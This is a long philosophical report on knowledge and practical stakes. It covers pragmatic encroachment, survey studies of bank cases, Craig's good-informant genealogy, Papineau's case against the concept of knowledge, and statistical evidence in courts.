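Contextualism faces the opposite objection. If the speaker's stakes set the standard, someone with nothing to lose should be willing to say that a person with a great deal to lose knows when the bank opens. But speakers usually take the other person's situation into account. DeRose replies, correctly, that contextualism allows this, but his reply doesn't explain why they do it.

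Grimm, in *Knowledge, Practical Interests, and Rising Tides*, adds a case in which neither the speaker nor the acquaintance has anything to lose. Our colleague Allan has told us that he will lose his flat if he can't deposit his wages in time, and has asked us whether the bank will be open. We then hear the acquaintance say that it will be, because it was open two months ago. Grimm thinks we would naturally deny that she knows. He concludes that the standard for knowledge rises with the stakes of anyone involved, whether the person whose knowledge is in question, the person judging them, or a third party who might rely on the belief.

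Almost any belief might matter enormously to somebody, so Grimm keeps the standard for knowledge from rising without limit by counting only people who might actually come to rely on the belief. He compares this with leaving a bowl of peanuts on a coffee table. The owner has a reason to move the bowl if a friend with a severe allergy has said they might drop in tomorrow, but not just because an allergic stranger could conceivably turn up.

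He supports his view with Edward Craig's account of where the concept of knowledge came from. Craig suggests that people first judged sources of information by their own needs, and gradually learned to consider other people's needs because they wanted others to do the same for them. The restaurant example fits this account well, since the chef has to think about diners who might actually order the sauce and can't say that the kitchen "knows" merely because the chef has nothing to lose.

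But people with less to lose can't tell how much the standard has risen. Suppose both guests might ask the host about the almond sandwich. On Grimm's view, the allergic guest raises the standard, so the host doesn't know that the sandwich has no peanut in it. The other guest, told only that the host doesn't know, might reasonably choose the cheese and miss the better sandwich. No single verdict suits both guests, but the host could help both by saying, "My flatmate said it was almond butter, and she's nearly always right," though each would have to think a little more.

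It isn't clear what the stakes are. Baumann (2024) complains in *What's A(t) Stake?* that philosophers have hardly discussed this, and distinguishes the stakes of events, of knowledge and of actions. For the allergic guest, for instance, whether the sandwich contains peanut matters a great deal if the host is about to serve it, but not at all if it stays in the fridge.

### Knowing more by caring less

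If raising the stakes can take knowledge away, lowering them should be able to restore it. Gillian Russell and John Doris object to this consequence: "Not giving a damn, however enviable in other respects, should not be knowledge-making." Herman Cappelen and Ernest Lepore give the example of someone who wants to know whether penguins eat fish. Instead of reading about penguins, this person could have a few drinks, and might know more once they stopped caring.

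Charity Anderson and John Hawthorne have found stranger cases, in which the risk of a mistake stays the same but something else changes. Suppose that Jones needs to deposit a cheque and isn't sure enough that the bank opens on Saturday. He then learns that queuing on Friday would make him miss his son's birthday party. Missing it would be so bad that he should go straight home, whether or not he takes it for granted that the bank will open on Saturday. He now passes the practical-adequacy test, so learning about the party may have given him knowledge of when the bank opens.

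The allergic guest gives an even simpler case. If the host throws away the almond sandwich, only the cheese one is left. Cheese is then the best choice whether or not the almond sandwich contained peanut, so the host passes the test. When only the first guest was coming, the host's evidence was good enough for knowledge, so it seems that the host can come to know what was in the almond sandwich by throwing it away.

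Fantl and McGrath answer that these cases count against the practical-adequacy test but not against the more basic idea about reliance. It would be absurd for Jones to say, "The party's on Friday, so I can assume the bank is open on Saturday." He should go home on Friday, but he can't stop worrying about the bank. Since he can't rely on its being open, the idea about reliance doesn't commit them to saying he knows that it is. They now prefer to say that a person knows something only if it is well enough supported to be one of that person's reasons for acting. The host in our example could say something similar, since the empty plate gives them no reason to feel relieved about the peanut.

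They accept that other odd cases remain. If Matt's appointment in Foxboro falls through, he may suddenly know that the train stops there, although he has learned nothing about trains. They reply that purists also have to let people regain knowledge quickly. Suppose you know that a politician took no money from her own foundation. Hackers then release emails that seem to show she did, and you stop knowing. A day later, the emails turn out to be forgeries. On a purist view you know again at once, and that also feels too quick.

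The comparison is partly fair, since it shows that we shouldn't trust every feeling that someone can't regain knowledge so easily. But Matt's case seems so strange because the news that his appointment is off has no bearing on where the train stops, whereas the news about the forgeries is relevant to whether the politician took the money.

*Pragmatic Encroachment* extends this reply by arguing that people who deny that knowledge varies with the stakes will still have to accept that some similar status does, and that this status will seem just as stable as knowledge. Being able to take something for granted is a plausible example. Matt can't take it for granted that the train stops at Foxboro while he has an appointment there, but he can once the appointment falls through. Yet it sounds odd for him to say, "They've cancelled, so I can take it for granted that the train stops at Foxboro." If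 purists can explain why this true statement sounds odd, defenders of pragmatic encroachment may be able to use the same explanation.

Grimm answers instead that other people's interests count too, so the standard doesn't collapse when one person stops caring. Neither you nor he may care about the 323rd entry in the phone directory for Wichita, Kansas, but someone might want to ring that number. The usual stakes for a topic therefore set a default standard, which is higher for dangerous currents at a beach than for a neighbour's phone number. This explains why someone can't learn about penguins by getting drunk. It also makes verdicts easier to pass on, because a waiter can assume that the chef had normal diners in mind. But the standard still rises when someone with unusually high stakes arrives, and drops when they leave. If an allergic diner walks into the restaurant, the kitchen staff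 could stop knowing what is in the soup, and a verdict the chef gave in the morning might no longer hold at lunch.

### Asking people about the bank

The bank cases were supposed to show how ordinary people use the word "know". Philosophers began to test this around 2010, and in most of the early studies people's verdicts didn't depend on the stakes.

The largest study of this kind is *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, by Rose, Machery and colleagues (2019). They collected answers from 4,504 people at nineteen sites in fifteen countries, with the stories translated into fourteen languages. Each person read one of two stories about Bob, who tells his wife that he knows the bank will be open on Saturday because he was there two weeks ago. In one story little depended on the deposit, and in the other a very important cheque depended on it. Both groups were told at the end that the bank would be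 open. The researchers first asked how important the deposit was, and kept only the 3,530 people who answered correctly. Of these, 85% in the low-stakes group and 82% in the high-stakes group said that Bob's claim to know was true. The three-point difference was statistically significant because the sample was so large, but Rose and colleagues rightly call it negligible.

Bob says he knows in both of Rose and colleagues' stories, whereas the husband in DeRose's pair says in the second story that he doesn't. This difference may explain why philosophers found DeRose's pair so convincing. Roeber notes that people who read a high-stakes story in which the character claims to know tend to agree with the character. They may be taking the character's word for it. Rose and colleagues worried that this deference could also hide a real effect of the stakes, so they added a question that let people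 say Bob only thought he knew.

Wu asked Chinese participants about knowledge and action together. The study used three pairs of stories, about a bank, a flight and coursework, and each person read only one. In the bank story, John has seen the bank open on a Saturday only once, six months earlier. In the first two experiments, people chose among four descriptions, which combined "John knows" or "John does not know" with "it is necessary to check" or "it is not necessary to check". Wu excluded people who misunderstood the stakes or had a philosophy degree, which left 272 people in each of the first two experiments and 346 in the third.

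| Experiment | "Knows", low stakes | "Knows", high stakes | "Needs to check", low stakes | "Needs to check", high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75.7% | 78.1% | 52.8% | 72.7% |
| Second | 72.7% | 78.5% | 47.7% | 72.9% |
| Third | 66.9% | 67.2% | not asked | not asked |

In the first experiment, people might have thought that John knew the bank was open on Saturday but needed to check its exact hours. The second experiment corrected this flaw. In the third, Wu asked whether the character knew without checking, in case people had assumed that anyone with so much at stake would check. The stakes made no significant difference to verdicts about knowledge in any of the three experiments, but in the first two they made a large difference to whether people thought the character needed to check.

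Fantl and McGrath need only one pair of cases in which the stakes affect knowledge, so a few failures to find an effect can't refute them. Wu replies that defenders of pragmatic encroachment chose the cases tested themselves. If ordinary verdicts don't change with the stakes in those cases, it is hard to see why we should expect them to change in others.

Ángel Pinillos did find an effect in 2012, by asking a different question. His participants read about Peter, a student who has finished a short paper. In one version of the story, the paper is a rough draft and typos won't matter, while in the other, he could lose his scholarship over a single typo. Pinillos asked how many times Peter would have to proofread the paper before he knew it had no typos. The median answer was two for the rough draft and five when the scholarship was at stake.

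Pinillos's question lets people change the amount of evidence, while the bank studies keep it fixed. The result is what we would expect if people thought that the standard for knowledge rose with the stakes. But people may instead have said how often Peter should proofread before handing the paper in, or how often he would. Wu cites a study in which participants often took such questions as asking them to predict what the character would do. Everyone can agree that Peter should, and probably would, proofread more often to save his scholarship.

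Porter and colleagues (2024), in *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, used both methods with seventeen populations in eleven countries, including some previously untested indigenous populations. They found that the stakes had no effect when the evidence was fixed, but did have one when they asked how much evidence a person would need. So the difference between the earlier studies probably came from the questions rather than the people. Porter and colleagues think people's beliefs about when to say someone knows don't match what they actually say.

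More recent experiments have tested whether people take back a claim to know. *The Stakes Effect* (2025) found that more people take it back when the stakes rise, whether the claim was about themselves or someone else. This is some evidence that stakes affect how people use the word "know". But someone who takes back "I know the bank will be open" might mean that the claim was never true, which neither pragmatic encroachment nor contextualism predicts. Or they might only want to stop somebody from relying on it, which a purist can easily accept.

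The results raise doubts about the principle about reliance as well as the bank cases. In Wu's second experiment, 113 people in the high-stakes group said that the character knew, and 78 of them (69%) also said that the character needed to check the same thing. In the low-stakes group, 34 of the 93 people who said that the character knew (37%) also said that the character needed to check. These people could all be mistaken, and Fantl and McGrath could still be right about what knowledge requires. But if most people are willing to say "he knows, but he has to check", a waiter who hears that the chef knows there are no nuts in the sauce should still ask whether it is safe for someone with an allergy.

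## Trust: marking out good informants

A waiter relies on the chef's word about a sauce because the waiter hasn't seen the supplier's certificates and might not understand them anyway. Most people, most of the time, depend on others in this way for things they can't check themselves, such as whether the road ahead is flooded or what a blood test showed. In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), the philosopher Edward Craig argued that this dependence explains why people have a concept of knowledge. They need to mark out those who can tell them the truth, and they do it by saying that those people know.

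### The woman up the tree

Craig imagined a small community that has language but no concept of knowledge. Kusch and McKenna (2018), in *The genealogical method in epistemology*, set out his story step by step. The members of the community talk face to face, cooperate, and have different skills. Suppose one of them wants to find out whether a tiger is coming, and can't see past the nearest bushes. On Craig's account, he needs an informant who is:

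1. likely enough to be right for his present needs;
2. honest;
3. able to get him to believe the answer;
4. within reach, here and now;
5. understandable to him;
6. recognisable to him as a good informant about tigers.

The last condition matters because even an excellent informant is no use to someone who can't pick her out. He has to look for a visible feature that normally goes with having the right answer, such as being at the top of a tall tree. Craig calls these features indicator properties. A good informant about illness will usually need several of them.

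Kusch and McKenna call someone who fits this description a protoknower. The six conditions describe a typical case, and people can still use the concept when one condition is missing. The concept differs from our concept of knowledge in that people apply it only to others. It also covers only people who can pass on what they have found out, and it depends on what one particular inquirer needs. Finally, its users don't distinguish between an informant who is right by luck and one who is right for good reasons.

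Queloz (2018) explains in *Genealogy and Knowledge-First Epistemology* that Craig's starting point owes something to the philosopher Bernard Williams. Williams complained that philosophers think like examiners, who already have the answer and ask whether somebody else knows it. Usually we are inquirers, who don't have the answer and ask who does. The clerk who could tell that the night guard was right by luck already had the answer, as an examiner does, which helps explain why the verdict was of so little use.

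### One flag for many people

The community now has a label for people who are good informants for one inquirer at one moment. Craig next has to explain how this label could develop into something like our concept of knowledge.

People begin to apply the concept of a good informant to themselves. When someone calls out "Who can tell me about the tiger?", the others have to consider whether they are well placed to answer. They also begin to recommend informants to one another, and this changes the standard a good informant has to meet.

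Suppose a boy saw a large shape leave a cave at dusk and says that the bear has gone. People who get that sort of glimpse are right about nine times in ten. For a hunter deciding which end of the valley to search first, the boy is a good informant, because a one in ten chance of starting at the wrong end hardly matters. But a family wants to sleep in the cave. If the hunter tells them to ask the boy, meaning only that the boy was good enough for tracking, the family could die.

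A hunter who wants to help therefore has to recommend only people who are good enough for the family. If others might pass the recommendation on, the informant has to be good enough for them too. Craig thinks the process ends with the idea of someone who is a good informant "whatever the particular circumstances of the inquirer". Such an informant has to satisfy even very demanding people, who won't rely on luck. If the boy had only dreamed that the bear had left, the family wouldn't want to sleep in the cave on his word, even if the cave happened to be empty.

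Two further changes make the classification depend less on any one inquirer. People start to treat a recommendation as itself an indicator property, so they will say that someone knows without having seen anything that marks her out as a good informant. And when they act as a group, they stop caring whether each of them can reach the informant, as long as someone in the group can.

This puts the hunter at a disadvantage, because people will no longer say that the boy knows, and the hunter may never hear about him. The arrangement can still be worthwhile, because people who recommend an informant often can't tell who will act on the recommendation. But taken to its limit, it rules out nearly everyone, since hardly anybody is likely enough to be right for every purpose. As Kusch and McKenna point out, Craig accepts this tension and uses it to explain why scepticism is tempting and why philosophers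 find it so hard to answer.

Craig also claims to explain why philosophers have produced so many rival definitions of knowledge. Some say that the fact must cause the belief, others that the belief must come from a reliable method, and others that the person must have good reasons. Each of these is a common but imperfect sign of a good informant, so each definition fits many cases and fails in others, as philosophers found in the decades after Gettier.

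Craig's account supports the claim that a verdict about whether someone knows is worth having only when it answers a question we ask for some purpose. He starts from such a question, "Whom should I ask?", which doesn't use the word "know". But the claim is no reason to lose interest in knowledge. Craig uses the concept's purpose to explain why knowledge excludes luck and why its standard is higher than most inquirers need, so asking about that purpose is the best way to make the concept interesting. It doesn't follow that every verdict is interesting, since some people who judge whether others know something, such as examiners, aren't looking for an informant.

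### Luigi isn't telling

MacBain, in *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants*, describes the good informant as central to Craig's method and perhaps its most problematic part. One difficulty is that many people who know something are bad informants. In Queloz's example, Luigi knows where he buried Mario's body but won't say. Also, some good informants don't seem to know, such as a nervous pupil who gets every date right while convinced she is guessing.

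Craig replies that people can introduce a concept to meet a need without every use of it meeting that need. This seems right, and Luigi's case is less of a problem than it looks. The detectives who say that Luigi knows where the body is can't simply ask him, but they can offer him a deal or follow his car. They have learned who has the information, even though they can't yet get it from him.

Mikkel Gerken gives examples further from Craig's purpose. Two friends interested in the history of astronomy might say that Galileo knew in 1616 that the Earth goes round the Sun. They aren't looking for an informant, because they already know that it does. In another example, Samson tells his wife Sally that there is coffee in the pot, forgetting that she hates coffee, and she answers irritably, "I know there is." Kusch and McKenna suggest that the friends mean that Galileo was a good informant in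 1616. Their account of Sally's remark is strained: they suggest she is presenting herself as a good informant about the coffee, which tells Samson that she doesn't need one.

Kusch and McKenna's better answer is that a concept can have more than one function. Other philosophers have proposed that people say "knows" to signal that an inquiry is over, to give their word, to sort out who deserves blame, or to honour someone. In Kusch and McKenna's examples, a screwdriver is for turning screws, even if someone uses it as a murder weapon. A beer glass is for holding beer and for looking attractive, but holding beer comes first. Kusch and McKenna say that nobody has worked out any of the alternatives in as much detail as Craig has worked out his account, but they don't claim to have shown that finding informants comes first in the same way.

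They do suggest one reason to think that it might. People can stop inquiring without having a general word for stopping, but they need some sign to point out a good informant to others. Kusch and McKenna doubt that this will persuade everyone, because Michael Williams holds that the people in Craig's story could get the information they need without any word for knowing. The tiger example supports Williams. "Ask the woman up the tree" points her out and tells the listener why she is worth asking. A general word is useful mainly when the speaker has forgotten what made the informant good, or when explaining it would take too long.

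### A model of needs

Craig has no evidence that a community like this ever existed. Miranda Fricker warned that such stories can provide "a blank canvas" on which philosophers paint whatever they already believed. Kusch and McKenna reply that Craig is building a model, much as physicists do when they leave out friction. One can ask whether each step is plausible and whether the resulting concept works like ours.

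The second test is easier to pass than it sounds, because Craig already knew how people use "know" when he wrote the story and could choose steps that led to that use. A story that began with a need to predict what other people will do might lead to the same use. Kusch and McKenna concede that someone could develop such a rival story.

Queloz thinks the early concept in the story probably never existed. The later steps add complications that Craig had left out to keep the model simple, rather than describing later times. Real people would have faced those complications from the start, because they always had neighbours with different needs and so needed a label that suited more than one of them. Kusch and McKenna add that both kinds of use exist today. Someone who asks a passer-by for the nearest chemist wants an informant who will do for now, while the editors of a scientific journal have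 to consider readers with very different needs.

Craig's model leaves out some things that matter a great deal for trust. Bernard Williams objected that Craig takes cooperation for granted, although an informant may gain by lying. Fricker objected that Craig ignores prejudice. If the men in the community wrongly think that women can't judge tigers, they will ignore the woman up the tree and call her ignorant. Kusch and McKenna accept both objections and think that a fuller version of the story could include them. Even so, the flag marks only the people whom others take to be good informants, so it can miss the woman even though she may be the best informant they have.

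### Hannon's version

The philosopher Michael Hannon has done the most to develop Craig's idea. Hannon (2018) notes that some scholars call knowledge an incoherent notion and others call it a myth, and proposes to meet such doubts by asking why people talk about knowing. In *What's the point of knowledge?*, he calls this approach function-first epistemology. His answer, which is close to Craig's, is that people use the concept of knowledge to identify reliable informants, and that human survival and cooperation depend on this ability.

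Hannon reports that "know" is one of very few words that seem to have an equivalent in every human language. This suggests that the concept meets a need all societies share. But that need isn't necessarily to identify good informants, since people everywhere also have to predict what their neighbours will do.

In *Fallibilism and the value of knowledge*, Hannon (2014) also argues that the purpose of the concept of knowledge supports fallibilism, the view that people can know something on evidence that doesn't guarantee its truth. One possible reason is that if only people who couldn't possibly be wrong counted as knowing, the concept would mark out nobody, and inquirers would need another word for the people worth asking.

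*The Practical Origins of Epistemic Contextualism* (2013) argues that the purpose of marking out good informants supports contextualism, the view that the standard for "knows" depends on practical interests. This would relieve the tension in Craig's story, because the standard wouldn't have to rise until it suited every conceivable inquirer. But it also brings back the problem with passing verdicts on to others, since the hunter could truly say "The boy knows" when the family still shouldn't sleep in the cave.

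John MacFarlane's relativism offers a different solution, on which people who assess a claim to know should always apply the standard that matters to them now, whatever standard the speaker had in mind. The family would then judge for themselves whether "The boy knows" was true, and nobody would have to remember how much the hunter had at stake. Kusch and McKenna answer that remembering this can be worth the effort, because the family then knows that the hunter's recommendation isn't meant for people in their position. In either case, the family can't just adopt the hunter's verdict, but has to find out something about the boy or the hunter.

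### Whether knowledge can come first

Timothy Williamson, who thinks that knowledge is too basic to define, objects to Craig's starting point, which is that human beings need true beliefs. He asks why Craig doesn't say that they need knowledge, which would be the right place to start if knowledge is more basic than true belief.

Queloz replies that Craig doesn't have to choose. The man behind the bushes needs the truth about the tiger, and the story works equally well whether he comes to believe that truth or to know it. A protoknower doesn't have to believe what she says either, as long as she is likely enough to be right and can persuade the inquirer. So Craig hasn't built the concept of knowledge out of the concept of belief.

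Queloz distinguishes the order in which concepts are explained from the order in which they developed, so a basic concept can still have developed out of simpler ones. Even if we can't define knowledge using simpler concepts, and need it to explain what seeing and remembering are, people may have had reasons to develop it. If we can't break the concept into parts, we also can't explain its usefulness by the usefulness of its parts, which gives us more reason to want an explanation like Craig's. Kusch and McKenna are less sympathetic to Williamson. They think Craig removes one motive for treating knowledge as basic, because he offers another project to pursue once the search for a definition has failed.

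Queloz also suggests a possible reason to care about knowledge for its own sake, drawing on Bernard Williams's work on truthfulness. If people told the truth only when it benefited them, they would lie whenever lying benefited them more, and nobody could rely on anybody. The practice of sharing information is stable only if most people value truthfulness for itself, so truthfulness is useful partly because people don't treat it as merely useful. Queloz thinks something similar might hold for knowledge, since good informants have to be truthful.

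If so, someone who insists on asking what each knowledge verdict is for could weaken a practice that everyone depends on. But the argument works much better for truthfulness than for knowledge. An informant who doesn't care about honesty may well lie, but one who cares about honesty and accuracy will tell people the same things whether or not she also cares if her accurate beliefs count as knowledge.

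### Papineau's stone age

A story about where a concept came from can also count against it. Papineau, whose claim that the concept of knowledge does harm appeared at the beginning of this report, tells a story of this kind. Besides his journal article, he wrote an essay for the magazine *Aeon* in 2019, which two bloggers quoted at length in order to disagree with it, in *Can't We Just Dispense with Knowledge?* (2019), and *Knowledge is awesome* (2019). His argument goes roughly like this:

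1. People in the stone age thought of knowledge as something that comes from direct contact with a fact, and used the idea to work out what others would do.
2. Human beings later acquired the concept of belief. They could then distinguish people whose beliefs fit the facts, people whose beliefs don't, and people with no opinion.
3. This is enough to predict what each of them will do, and to explain why true beliefs are worth having.
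4. So the concept of knowledge no longer has a job.
5. It still makes people prefer direct evidence to statistics that are more likely to be right.
6. So we should get rid of it.

*Knowledge is awesome* asks what facts are if they aren't knowledge. That objection fails, because there can be facts that nobody knows, such as how a coin landed when no one looked. A better objection is that you must already know the facts to divide people into those with true beliefs and those with false ones. Someone who knows where the bananas are can predict who will find them and who will look in the wrong place. Someone who is hungry and has no idea where the bananas are can't sort people this way and, like Craig's inquirer, has to decide whom to follow. Craig chose not to start from the wish to explain other people's behaviour, because he thought it was hard to say how widespread that wish is. So even if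 step 3 is true, it doesn't establish step 4.

Papineau could reply that the hungry person should follow whoever is most likely to be right, and that we can measure this with probabilities, without using the concept of knowledge. This reply needs a full answer, which comes after the discussion of harm.

### Washing machines and lottery tickets

Papineau's main example of harm is courts' reluctance to convict on statistics, but he thinks people make the same mistake throughout everyday life. Shoppers trust a neighbour's recommendation of a washing machine more than the careful statistics in the consumer magazine *Which?*. A friend's accident makes people want insurance, even when the figures show the risk is tiny.

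The mistake about washing machines can be large. Suppose a survey of 1,000 owners finds that 120 of their machines (12%) broke down within three years. The neighbour has had no trouble with the same model. Counting her as one more owner changes the figure to 120 out of 1,001, or 11.99%, so her recommendation should make almost no difference to anyone who has read the survey.

The concept of knowledge is less clearly to blame. The neighbour knows that her own machine works but not that the model is reliable, and someone strict about knowledge would tell her so. Similarly, a person whose friend has had an accident knows about the accident but knows nothing new about their own chances. People who make these mistakes are giving too much weight to a vivid case, and asking "Do you really know that?" might help them notice.

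A commenter on the first blog adds that you may know whether your neighbour is hard on machines, but you have no idea who collected the statistics or what they wanted to prove. This doesn't make the neighbour's word better evidence than a good survey, but it shows that a person who relies on a survey is also relying on an informant.

Papineau's lottery example fits his diagnosis better. People buy tickets at terrible odds because, they tell themselves, they don't know they won't win. Then they read in the newspaper that they had only four of the six numbers, decide they now know they have lost, and throw the ticket away. Papineau points out that their chance of holding the winning ticket may have gone up, if the newspaper sometimes misprints numbers. *Knowledge is awesome* calls this a terrible example and asks how unreliable newspapers are supposed to be.

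In a lottery that draws six numbers from 59 and pays out only to people who match all six, a ticket's chance of winning is 1 in 45,057,474. There are 20,670 ways to match exactly four numbers, so the chance of doing that is about 1 in 2,180. If a newspaper misprints exactly two of the winning numbers with probability e, a ticket that matches exactly four of the printed numbers has about an e/20,670 chance of being the winner. This is higher than the original chance if e is more than about 1 in 2,180. If the newspaper makes this mistake once in 1,000 draws, the ticket's chance is about 1 in 20.7 million, more than twice what it was before.

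Papineau could be right about the probability, which people overlook when they think "now I know I've lost". But if the prize is £5 million, the ticket in the bin is worth about 24 pence. Buying the ticket was probably a more expensive mistake than throwing it away, and the concept of knowledge seems to contribute to that mistake too. "I don't know that I'll lose" is true as most people understand "know", but it is a bad reason to spend two pounds every week.

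*Can't We Just Dispense with Knowledge?* suggests that Papineau is really arguing about what should count as justification. If good statistics were enough for knowledge, people could keep the concept and stop making the mistake. But they would then have to say they know their lottery ticket will lose, which most people now refuse to do. Papineau and the paper's author could give a shopper the same advice about washing machines, and to that extent they are arguing about a word.

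### Monkeys and small children

Kusch and McKenna mention that psychologists could test whether children's understanding of knowledge develops as Craig's story would suggest. In *Knowledge before belief*, Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues (2021) gather much relevant evidence and argue that the ability to attribute knowledge is more basic than the ability to attribute belief. Many philosophers and psychologists had assumed the reverse, that thinking "she knows" depends on first being able to think "she believes".

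Some of their evidence comes from monkeys. A monkey watches a person see a piece of fruit go into one of two boxes. If the person then reaches for the wrong box, the monkey looks longer, as if surprised. But if the fruit moves while the person can't see it, the monkey doesn't seem to expect the person to reach for the old box. The monkey appears to keep track of who knows where the fruit is, but not of who has a false belief about it. Human children understand that someone is ignorant before they reliably understand that someone is mistaken, and adults are quicker to judge what a person knows than what a person thinks.

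These findings support the first two steps of Papineau's argument, since they suggest that the concept of knowledge is the older one. They don't support his conclusion, because a concept can be very old and still useful, as the concept of food is. And if adults can attribute knowledge faster than belief, then someone who replaced every thought about knowledge with a thought about belief and probability would have to work harder. Papineau can fairly answer that quick judgments are often worse, but he then has to show that avoiding those errors is worth the extra effort.

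In another experiment, the fruit comes out of the box and goes straight back in while the person can't see. The person's belief about where it is remains true, but monkeys no longer seem to expect the person to reach for the right box. Perhaps the monkeys merely lose track when something moves. Still, it may take very little sophistication to treat a lucky true belief differently from knowledge, whereas in Craig's model people learn to do so only at a late stage. If Queloz is right that the model's steps aren't in chronological order, this doesn't refute Craig, but it makes it risky to read the model as history.

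Phillips and colleagues think that the main function of attributing knowledge is to learn from others about the world, which is close to what Craig and Hannon say. The monkeys don't fit that view easily, because they don't ask one another questions. Knowing who has seen the fruit more obviously helps them get to it first. The ability may have begun as a way of predicting rivals, as Papineau's story suggests, and humans may have put it to better use, learning from one another, once they could talk.

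### Would percentages do instead?

Suppose people gave probabilities instead of saying "I know". This would help only if the probabilities were calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the things a person calls 80% likely turn out to be true. The boy who saw the shape leave the cave could say "90%". The hunter would then set off up the valley and the family would sleep elsewhere. Neither would have to worry about whose standard the boy had in mind, which is a clear improvement on hearing only whether he knows.

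Weather forecasts already work like this. Few people ask whether the forecaster knows that it will rain, and most can do something sensible with a 30% chance. But forecasters make thousands of predictions of the same kind that anyone can check the next day. Calibration alone also doesn't make a forecast useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who said "30%" every morning would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

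Most informants have no such record. The host who was thinking of giving an almond sandwich to a guest with a peanut allergy needed to be more than about 99.5% sure that it contained no peanut, and was only 98% sure. The flatmate who made it might have described 100 sandwiches and got every one right. Someone who is right 99.5% of the time has about a 61% chance of doing that, but someone who is right 98% of the time still has a 13% chance. So even a perfect record wouldn't settle whether the flatmate is right 99.5% of the time or only 98%, and nobody has a record that long for a stranger at a market stall.

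People who can't consult a record have to go by features they can observe, as Craig's inquirer does. The stallholder made the sandwiches this morning, has the jar on the counter, and doesn't hesitate when asked. If the stallholder says "99.7%" instead of "I know", the customer learns how sure the stallholder is, but still has to decide whether to trust the stallholder's numbers. People who gave up the concept of knowledge would still need a way to pick out good sources of probabilities.

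It is also harder to hold someone to a percentage. If a stallholder says "I know there are no peanuts in it" and there are, the customer can complain at once. If the stallholder had said "95%", one sandwich with peanuts would do little to show that the estimate was wrong. Michael Williams thinks that mature human knowledge is tied to this sort of accountability, and that this is why people need an explicit word for knowledge.

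On the other hand, saying that someone "knows" something hides how much reliability is lost as people pass information along. If a message goes through five people, each of whom independently has a 95% chance of repeating it correctly, there is only about a 77% chance that all five do. The last person may still say "They know the bridge is open" as confidently as the first. If people passed on a percentage instead, they would at least have a reminder to lower it each time, although few would do the calculation in practice.

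A listener who doubts that an informant knows can ask "How do you know?" and will usually hear something like "I saw the jar". That answer is more useful to a person with an allergy than "I know" or "98%", because they can judge for themselves how easily someone could misread a jar. The "knowledge" label is hardest to replace, but also most likely to be wrong, when the listener can't ask because the informant has gone home or the message has passed through too many people for anyone to remember where it started.

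## Convicting: whether a court needs to know

Unlike a customer who can walk away from a stallholder they don't trust, a criminal court has to convict or acquit on whatever evidence it has, and somebody suffers if it gets this wrong. Papineau thinks that courts acquit people who are very probably guilty because they want to know that the accused did it, and that a high enough probability should satisfy them. Many philosophers and lawyers think that courts are right to acquit in such cases, but they disagree about whether knowledge has anything to do with it. This section is about what the court knows, not what the accused knew.

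### The bus and the prison yard

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher 2012) begins with a bus that injures someone. In one version, an eyewitness says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company, and she is right about such things roughly 70% of the time. In the other, nobody saw whose bus it was, but Blue Bus owns about 70% of the buses in the area. Someone who sues over an injury normally has to show only that their claim is more likely true than not, so 70% ought to be enough in both versions. Courts will accept the eyewitness's word, but they typically won't find against a company because of its market share. Yet a court that found against Blue Bus in 100 cases of either kind would be wrong in about 30 of them.

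In the criminal version, a witness sees from a distance 24 of the 25 prisoners in a prison yard attack and kill a guard, while the other one hides. The witness can't tell which prisoner hid, and there is no other evidence. Prosecutors charge Jones, one of the 25. The probability that he is guilty is 24/25, or 0.96, but most people think the court should acquit him. Littlejohn's example of the singing prisoners is a less violent version of this case.

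A calculation like the host's suggests that the court should convict. If convicting an innocent person is k times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and p is the probability of guilt, the expected harm of convicting is k(1 − p) and the expected harm of acquitting is p. Convicting is therefore better when p is above k/(k + 1). The English judge William Blackstone said that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means k is 10, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91, and the probability of guilt is above it for Jones and for each of the other 24 prisoners. A court that tried them all would convict all 25, although it could be certain that one of them was innocent.

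An eyewitness's reliability is a matter of percentages, just as the market share is, so that can't be what distinguishes the two kinds of evidence. Chiao (2023) points out in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law* that there would be little point in calling eyewitnesses if people weren't generally able to recognise and remember what they saw.

### Two losing tickets

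Enoch and colleagues find the same pattern outside the law. Most people deny that you can know from the odds alone that your lottery ticket has lost, even if it had only a one-in-a-million chance of winning. Now suppose your ticket is for a smaller lottery, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning, and the newspaper prints winning numbers that aren't yours. If the paper misprints about one result in a thousand, the chance that you have won is again about one in a million. But most people would say that you now know you have lost.

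If your ticket had won, the odds alone would still have led you to believe that it had lost. But the newspaper would most probably have printed your numbers, and reading them would have led you to believe that you had won. Philosophers call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false.

This test also separates the two bus cases. If the bus had belonged to another company, the eyewitness would most probably not have said it was a Blue Bus, and the court would not have found against Blue Bus. But Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the buses, so a court that relied on market share would still have found against it. Similarly, if Jones had been the prisoner who hid, the witness would still have seen 24 men attack the guard, and a court that relied on the numbers would still have convicted him.

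Philosophers have found counterexamples to the idea that knowledge requires sensitivity, and Enoch and colleagues don't insist on that requirement. They claim only that a sensitive belief is better than an insensitive one, other things being equal. Michael Pardo thinks that in law we should care about safety instead. A verdict is safe, roughly, if it could not easily have been wrong. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019), Enoch and Spectre doubt that safety has much value here.

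Martin Smith notes that if an eyewitness was wrong, we expect an explanation, such as bad light or a lie. If we relied on the market share and were wrong, there is nothing to explain, because we knew from the start that 30% of the buses belonged to someone else. Georgi Gardiner argues that a court wrongs an innocent defendant if its only explanation for the mistake is that some mistakes are bound to happen. Chiao answers that someone who spends years in prison for a crime he didn't commit is wronged no less when an eyewitness's testimony put him there. That seems right about the prisoner, but an explanation may still help the court avoid repeating the mistake.

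Sensitivity can be hard to judge, even in the prison yard. If Jones had held back, there might have been only 23 attackers. The probability of his guilt would then have been 0.92, and a court that required 0.95 would have acquitted him. So whether his conviction is sensitive may depend on whether another prisoner would have taken his place, which seems irrelevant to whether the court should convict him.

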